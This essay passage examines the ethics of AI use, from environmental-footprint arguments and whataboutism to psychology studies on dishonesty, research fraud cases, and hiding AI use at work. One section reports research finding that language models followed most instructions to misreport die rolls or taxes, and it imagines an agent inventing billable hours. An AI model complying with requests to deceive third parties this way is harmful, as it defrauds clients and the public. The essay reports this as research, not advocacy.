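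Much of the dispute is therefore about whether AI is worth the resources it uses, as Boyd says, but the answer depends on what it is used for. Thinking chatbot poetry is worthless doesn't by itself give a critic reason to object to AI that helps radiologists find cancers. Masley agrees that value matters, and says in *A few meta points on my posts on AI and the environment* (2025) that he would change his mind if AI weren't valuable enough to justify the energy and water it uses. He considers this unlikely because he uses chatbots at least hourly.

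### When a comparison changes the subject

Whataboutism is answering a complaint about one wrong by bringing up another. *The Moral Panic Over AI's Carbon Footprint* (Orbiting Frog, 2026) comes close to this. It estimates that a typical British adult's flights cause 100 to 200 kilograms of emissions a month, and that their meat causes about as much as their driving. It then accuses people of "virtue signalling without the maths" if they call AI an environmental crisis but ignore their own beef and Christmas flights. The figures may help readers decide what to cut, but the accusation is about the critics' motives.

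Belshaw calls Masley's whole essay whataboutism. He objects that companies are pushing AI into everything, so people almost have to use it, and cites an estimate that AI's demand for water could exceed half of Britain's annual use by 2027. Masley thinks environmentalists are too quick to allege whataboutism.

Masley has a good case if the question is whether to give up a chatbot for the sake of the climate, because answering it requires comparing the chatbot's emissions with the rest of a person's footprint. He estimates that skipping a flight to Europe saves as much carbon as skipping 10 million prompts. Masley reports in *A short summary of my argument that using ChatGPT isn't bad* that worries about the impact of individual prompts led some large organisations to refuse requests to buy chatbots, and those organisations needed this comparison.

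Masley also warns against misleading comparisons. In an interview with the Carnegie Endowment (2026), he points out that although a digital clock uses a million times as much power as an analogue watch, this is no reason to think the clock is bad, because both use almost no power.

Cal Innes, the digital sustainability adviser who complained that companies shift responsibility to consumers, grants in *Should we worry about the environmental impact of our own use* (2026) that a text prompt causes a fraction of a gram of emissions, far less than a cheeseburger. But he argues that emissions are "negligible" only for a single prompt, not in total. ChatGPT was handling about 2.5 billion prompts a day in July 2025. At Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours each, they would use 600 megawatt-hours a day, excluding images, video and every other chatbot.

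Over a year, this comes to about 0.22 terawatt-hours, or less than 0.05% of what the world's data centres used in 2025. Innes also imagines a couple of billion people each sending a hundred or so prompts a day, which would take about 17.5 terawatt-hours a year, or 3.6% of the same total. So Innes is right that negligible amounts can add up to something worth managing, and Masley is right that text chats are a small part of the problem. Masley compares a prompt to a candy bar, which isn't extravagant just because the world spends tens of billions of dollars on candy. That is a fair defence of one person's use, but it doesn't settle how many data centres to build.

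The size of a larger problem is also a poor reason to ignore a smaller one. In September 2026 the climate writer Ketan Joshi criticised Al Gore's remarks on AI in the *Financial Times*. Joshi (2026) asks what would happen if we dismissed every climate measure that cuts emissions less than dealing with methane from landfill. We would lose many measures that together cut emissions a great deal. Dealing with landfill methane ranks below electric cars, and other measures rank above those, so the same reasoning would leave us with only the top-ranked one. Joshi adds that if developers built all the gas power planned for data centres, it would emit as much as the British economy.

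Masley's own rule is to compare a person's AI use with their footprint, and the AI industry with other industries. By that rule, the footprint of a pair of jeans is no reason to dismiss a complaint about the AI industry's gas turbines in Memphis.

In 2025, Innes asked whether it was fair to single out overworked academics for using AI when nobody questions their video streaming or webcams. He insisted that this wasn't whataboutism, and he was right, because he used the comparison to redirect the complaint to developers rather than end it.

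### The colleague who reports false citations

Suppose a researcher who uses a chatbot to tidy up drafts notices that a colleague's paper cites five studies that don't exist. The researcher tells the journal, and the colleague replies, "You use AI as well."

The researcher's own use of AI has no bearing on whether the accusation is true, which the journal can test by looking for the studies. It doesn't make the researcher a hypocrite either, because the complaint is about inventing sources, not using AI. A researcher who checks their own references follows the same rule they apply to the colleague. The same is true of the council officer, who uses a chatbot for letters but hasn't invented sources or padded a bill. However, the officer might lack the standing to blame the consultant for supporting an AI company.

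If the researcher has also published invented references and kept quiet about it, the colleague can fairly object to being blamed by them. But the researcher can report a fact without blaming anyone. The journal's editors need to know about the five studies no matter who finds them, and they can assign blame if necessary. The American Bar Association's model rules similarly require lawyers to report certain serious misconduct by other lawyers, with no exemption for lawyers who have misbehaved themselves. The researcher should report the studies and correct their own papers.

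### The opponent of AI who flies

Suppose an opponent of AI takes four return flights a year between San Francisco and New York, and tells the council's consultant to stop using a chatbot because of the climate. One of those flights emits as much as nearly 800 years of the consultant's prompts. If the opponent regards the flights as nobody else's business, the consultant can reasonably say "I don't have to take that from you". But it would be better to reply that the prompts do very little harm, because that reply would work just as well against someone who never flies.

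The flights matter less if the opponent regrets them and is cutting down, or takes them to care for a parent. They are irrelevant if the objection is that AI companies took books without permission or left data labellers traumatised, because flying does neither.

The opponent can also campaign for a carbon tax that covers both data centres and aircraft. Frequent flyers who support it are asking to pay more themselves, so it would be hard to accuse them of making an exception in their own favour.

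## Does one compromise lead people to others?

The consultant might drop the moral argument and predict instead that people who have compromised themselves once, by using a tool they believe is harmful, are more likely to compromise themselves again. Psychologists can test this claim about behaviour. If it is true, firms have a reason to check the work of staff who feel guilty about using AI, but a false bill would still be unacceptable.

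### The counterfeit sunglasses

The closest experiments involve counterfeit fashion. Gino, Norton and Ariely (2010), in *The Counterfeit Self*, gave female students genuine designer sunglasses that cost about $300, but told some of them that the glasses were counterfeit. While wearing them, the students had five minutes to search 20 grids of numbers for pairs that added up to 10. They put their worksheets in a recycling box and reported their own scores, earning 50 cents for each grid they said they had solved. The worksheets looked anonymous, but small differences in the numbers let the researchers match each one to a report.

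In the first experiment, with 85 students, a computer supposedly detected a preference for counterfeit or authentic products and sent each student to a box of sunglasses. Of those who thought their glasses were fake, 71% inflated their scores, compared with 30% of the others. The second experiment openly assigned 91 students at random, and the figures were 69% and 26%. The students with "fake" glasses solved 7.0 grids on average but claimed 9.7, which earned them about $1.35 more than they were due. The others overclaimed by about 39 cents.

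A later experiment with 100 students added a group who were told nothing about where their glasses came from. In this group 42% cheated, compared with 74% of those told their glasses were counterfeit and 30% of those told theirs were authentic. This suggests that the counterfeit label increased cheating, but with only 33 or 34 students in each group, the true difference between the counterfeit and uninformed groups could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 54 percentage points.

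Gino and colleagues thought that wearing a counterfeit makes people feel fake, which leads them to cheat. The students with "counterfeit" glasses did report feeling more alienated from themselves. But they may also have concluded that researchers who hand out goods from a box marked "fake sunglasses" don't care much about honesty.

Even if the results are sound, they don't transfer easily to AI. The students believed that their glasses were fake, not that somebody had suffered in making them. A consultant who passes off a chatbot's prose as their own might well feel like a fraud, but one who uses a chatbot openly and worries about data labellers has less reason to.

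### Can we trust the result?

No independent team seems to have directly replicated the sunglasses experiments. The task with the grids came from a 2008 study by Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely, who reported that people cheated less after trying to list the Ten Commandments. The Association for Psychological Science's *Replication Project Investigates Effect of Moral Reminders on Cheating Behavior* reports that 19 laboratories, with 4,674 participants in total, could not reproduce that result. This is a reason to distrust small experiments in which a slight nudge changes how much people cheat, though it doesn't show that the sunglasses had no effect.

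Two of the three researchers who wrote the sunglasses paper have had other work retracted or challenged over its data. *Data Falsificada #5* (2026), a post on a blog run by three behavioural scientists, summarises the case against one of them, Francesca Gino. In 2023 the bloggers published evidence of fraud in four papers that she had co-written. Journals retracted all four, and Harvard fired her after a long investigation. *Harvard’s Gino Report Reveals How A Dataset Was Altered* (Simmons, 2024) explains that, in one case, the investigators compared the published data with a file from Gino's survey account and could see which values had changed.

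The November 2026 post adds a fifth paper, about an experiment in which teams folded T-shirts. The file behind the published results lists Gino as its author. The number of shirts in that file differs from the number in a research assistant's earlier file for 29 of the 159 participants who appear in both. Gino denies falsifying data. Her lawsuit against Harvard was ongoing in July 2026, with a trial scheduled for December, according to Simonsohn (2026), in *Metadata Falsificada*.

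Ariely co-wrote one of the four retracted papers, about whether people are more honest if they sign a form at the top. The journal had already retracted it in 2021 because somebody had fabricated the data in another of its experiments, on car mileage. Ariely had supplied those data and denied fabricating them. Data Colada's *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* (2026) concluded that somebody had also tampered with the data in a 2002 paper by Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch on deadlines and procrastination. Another team had failed to replicate one of the 2002 paper's experiments, and Ariely had earlier said that the files might not contain the real data. After seeing Data Colada's analysis, Ariely and Wertenbroch asked the journal to retract the paper.

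None of this published evidence concerns the sunglasses experiments, and the journal doesn't appear to have retracted the paper that reported them. Michael Norton, the third author, did not write any of the papers in these cases. But Data Colada said in 2023 that perhaps dozens more of Gino's papers contained fake data. On the website Many Co-Authors, her collaborators reported who had handled the data for each study. The site lists her as involved in collecting the data for all four sunglasses experiments, though its organisers did not check the collaborators' reports. Gino declined to take part, and argued in *Reactions to the Many Co-Authors Project* that the project let others blame her for their own flawed studies.

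One of the four retracted papers also claimed that feeling inauthentic makes people feel immoral, which is very close to Gino and colleagues' explanation for the sunglasses effect. So the theory has lost some of its support even if the sunglasses data are genuine. It would be unfair to call the experiments fraudulent, but their results need independent replication before anyone relies on them.

### Do small lies grow?

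In a study published in 2016, the neuroscientist Neil Garrett and colleagues, including Ariely, tested whether people who lie once go on to tell bigger lies. Each of the 80 participants saw a clear picture of a jar of coins and advised a partner, who had a worse picture, on how much money was in it. In some rounds, participants earned more if the partner guessed too high, at the partner's expense. Their exaggerations grew as these rounds went on, but did not grow when lying helped only the partner.

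Twenty-five of these participants did the task in a brain scanner. The amygdala, a region involved in emotion, responded less to self-serving lies as people told more of them, and a larger drop in its response predicted a larger increase in the next lie. Garrett and colleagues concluded that people get used to being dishonest. This may be right, but the scanner results come from a small sample and need a large replication. Participants might also have lied more because they gradually realised that nothing would happen to them.

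Evidence on slippery slopes from studies that didn't use brain scans is mixed. David Welsh and colleagues reported in 2015, from four studies, that people cheated more if temptations increased gradually than if they faced a large one suddenly. Nils Köbis and colleagues found the opposite for bribery in 2017. In their game, players competing for a prize could bribe the official who awarded it. Across four studies, players were more likely to offer a serious bribe if they could do so from the start than if they had first offered a minor one.

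These experiments followed one kind of dishonesty over time. A consultant who pads one bill by an hour may find it easier to pad the next by three, so an employer could reasonably treat the first padded hour as serious. But Garrett's participants knew from the start that they were misleading their partners. Subscribing to a chatbot deceives nobody, so it isn't clear that it would lead to other lapses in the same way.

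### Making amends

People who feel guilty sometimes behave better afterwards, an effect psychologists call moral cleansing. If the effect is common, a consultant who regrets using a harmful tool might check the references with extra care.

Uri Gneezy, Alex Imas and Kristóf Madarász tested this in 2014 with games in which people could earn money by deceiving someone. Those who had lied were more willing to give to charity soon afterwards than those who had told the truth, and the difference faded if the request came later. Participants chose whether to lie, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but the fading suggests that a temporary feeling played a part.

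A better-known experiment provides much weaker evidence. In 2009 Sonya Sachdeva and colleagues asked 46 students to write a story about themselves using kind words such as "generous", unkind words such as "greedy", or neutral words, and then asked them to donate to charity. Students who had used unkind words offered $5.30 on average, the neutral group $2.71, and those who had used kind words $1.07. Irene Blanken and colleagues tried to repeat the experiment three times, with 105, 150 and 940 people, and did not find that kind words reduced donations. Amanda Rotella and Pat Barclay also looked for moral cleansing, in an online experiment whose plan they had published in advance, and found no evidence of it.

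Donating to charity is also an odd way to make amends to someone else. A guilty consultant might give $50 to a writers' fund and still not open the two references.

### Permission from good deeds

Moral licensing is the proposed tendency to behave worse after doing something good, as the students given kind words in Sachdeva's study seemed to do. Because it starts from a good deed, it cannot explain why someone who has done wrong by using a chatbot would then pad a bill. It better fits a manager who has chosen a model trained on licensed text and feels entitled to be less careful about the invoices.

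In 2010 Mazar and Chen-Bo Zhong reported that students who had shopped in an online store that sold mostly green products went on to lie and steal more than students who had used a conventional store. In 2019 Jan Urban and colleagues published three attempts to replicate this finding, and all failed.

The green-products study reported that buying something virtuous makes people cheat, and the sunglasses study, published in the same journal in the same year, reported that wearing something disreputable does too. It is hard to draw a conclusion from the two together. They could both be true in different circumstances, but a theory that doesn't specify those circumstances in advance can explain any result.

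A 2015 meta-analysis by Blanken and colleagues pooled 91 studies of moral licensing, with 7,397 participants, and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. The average published effect is usually too large because journals more readily publish positive results. In 2019 Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott applied two corrections for this publication bias. One reduced the effect to 0.18 and the other to roughly zero.

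Rotella and colleagues published a larger meta-analysis in 2025, covering 111 experiments and 21,335 people. The average effect was again 0.18. With an effect of this size, a randomly chosen person who had done a good deed would behave worse than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The average effect was 0.61 when somebody had observed the good deed and 0.14 when nobody had. After a correction for publication bias, the evidence for licensing was strong only when somebody had been watching.

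This suggests that moral licensing has more to do with reputation than with conscience. A firm that advertises its ethical choice of AI supplier may expect clients to forgive a careless report. A person who quietly switches to a better chatbot probably won't become less honest as a result.

### Handing the lie to a machine

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether people become less honest when a machine does the work. People saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents, and someone who reported a six every time earned 60.

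In the first study, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program do it for them. There were three ways to instruct the program. Some participants wrote a rule for each number on the die, such as "if it is a 2, report a 2". Others chose one of three sets of example reports for the program to learn from. The rest set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". A second study, with 801 people, let participants choose whether to delegate, and about half of them did. The results were almost the same:

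| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the numbers themselves | 95% |
| Wrote rules for the program | about 75% |
| Chose examples for the program | about 50% |
| Set a goal on the dial | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions make cheating easier because people don't have to spell out the lie. People who turn a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine, but if they have to write "if it is a 2, report a 6", they can see exactly what they are asking for.

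The figure for the dial should be interpreted with care because only one of its seven positions counted as honest. People who set it at random would have looked honest about 14% of the time, which is almost exactly the observed rate. Some may have seen a middle position as a sensible compromise rather than a request to lie. However, the researchers got similar results when they changed the dial's labels, and their main findings held when they compared the numbers reported instead of counting honest people. Half the participants who chose examples were also dishonest, and they could see false reports in the set they picked.

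Many professionals now instruct AI agents in much the same way. A consultant who tells an agent to "prepare an invoice that uses the full budget" can guess that it might invent hours, even though the consultant didn't tell it to. The consultant could avoid this by giving the agent the time records and telling it to bill only for the hours recorded.

In a third and a fourth study, which used written instructions, people were about as willing to ask a person to cheat as to ask a machine. In the third, 390 people wrote to a human or an AI model about how to report the rolls. By the writers' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for cheating, and the rate wasn't significantly higher for machines. In the fourth, participants earned money and then wrote instructions for declaring it, with a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted human agents to declare 85.0%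 of the income and machines to declare 82.9%.

The agents' responses differed much more. When told to cheat as much as possible, human agents complied only about 25% to 40% of the time, though they earned more by complying. The AI models followed about 95% of such instructions in the die task and about 60% in the tax task. A dishonest manager who depends on a junior colleague therefore risks a refusal, and can avoid that risk by using a machine that follows the instructions.

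The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, which are all old as of late 2026, so the rates may not hold for current ones. Telling the models that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity had a limited effect on most of them. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting the die roll, added to the end of the user's message. A firm could write similar bans for invoices and citations, but it would need to anticipate each kind of cheating.

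Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment in which group members had to contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss. Groups cooperated more when their members chose artificial agents to play for them. Choosing an agent meant committing to a plan in advance, which may have helped. In the die task, by contrast, delegation mainly let people avoid stating a lie.

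None of these participants had any reason to think the machines were harmful. The experiments therefore show how the way people use a tool affects their honesty, but they don't test the effect of guilt about the tool's origins.

### Blaming the machine afterwards

People also seem readier to blame AI for their own mistakes than for other people's. Mengchen Dong and Konrad Bocian tested this in three preregistered studies, published in 2024 with 1,259 participants in total, using scenarios in which a person and an AI system together caused harm. Participants judged the person more leniently when they imagined being that person, partly because they assigned more responsibility to the AI.

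The consultant who says "the tool did it" may therefore sincerely believe it, but would probably find the same excuse less convincing from a colleague. These judgements were about imagined cases, though, and people might behave differently with their own reputation at risk.

Blaming a machine may also help people avoid punishment. In a laboratory experiment by Till Feier, Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl, people whose delegated decisions harmed others escaped punishment more easily when they had delegated to a machine rather than to another person. This gives dishonest people a reason to delegate decisions to machines, as well as an excuse for the harm.

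### Why workers hide their use of AI

Many people feel guilty about using AI at work, but surveys suggest the guilt is mostly about effort and ability. In 2024 the software company Slack surveyed more than 17,000 office workers in 15 countries. Nearly half said they would be uncomfortable telling their manager they had used AI for common tasks, mainly because it felt like cheating and they might seem incompetent or lazy. In a survey of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, published in 2025, 57% of employees who used AI at work said they had hidden it and presented its work as their own.

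The worry about seeming lazy is well founded. In 2025, Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll published four experiments with about 4,400 people. Participants expected others to think less of them for using AI, and those who read about employees getting help from AI did rate them as lazier and less competent than employees who got other kinds of help. Managers who rarely used AI were less keen to hire people who used it. The penalty shrank when AI was clearly useful for the job.

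Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found in 13 experiments, also published in 2025, that people had less trust in someone who disclosed using AI. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when the professor admitted using it for grading, and clients' trust in a graphic designer who disclosed using it fell by 20%. But trust fell further when somebody else exposed the use of AI.

A worker who cares only about being trusted therefore faces a gamble. If disclosure costs D in lost trust, exposure costs E, and the chance of exposure is p, then hiding it is the better bet when

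p × E < D

If being caught hiding AI use is, for example, one and a half times as bad for a worker as disclosing it, the worker gains by hiding it unless the chance of being caught is above two thirds. Most workers probably think the chance is much lower, so a rule requiring disclosure won't work well if managers punish everyone who obeys it. Managers could make disclosure less harmful to workers by making it normal to mention AI and by judging the work on its quality.

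Hiding AI use might lead to further lapses. A consultant who has concealed using a chatbot can't easily ask a colleague to check its references, and billing only the hours worked would mean explaining why the job took much less time than usual. Any further lapses would come more from fear of other people's reactions than from a change in the consultant's character. This effect is plausible, but none of the surveys or experiments above measured it.

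### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have tested whether believing that AI is harmful changes how honestly people use it. The workers in Slack's survey were worried about cheating, so their answers don't show how they would behave if they were worried about emissions or data labellers.

The experiment wouldn't be difficult. Researchers could pay professionals to write a short report with a chatbot and record their hours. Half would first read an accurate article about the treatment of data labellers, and the other half an equally long article about something harmless. The researchers would plant a false reference in the chatbot's draft, then count how many people caught it, how many disclosed the chatbot and how many overstated their time. The first group should do worse if feeling compromised makes people careless, and better if guilt prompts them to make amends.

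An experiment testing whether a bad conscience about a tool leads people to other lapses would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in overbilling from 30% to 40%. That is roughly eight times as many as Gino and colleagues had in their sunglasses experiments. Researchers would also need to follow some participants for months, because a bad conscience may fade as people use the tool daily. A survey comparing worried users with unworried ones couldn't replace the experiment, since people who worry about data labellers may have been more careful with references to begin with.
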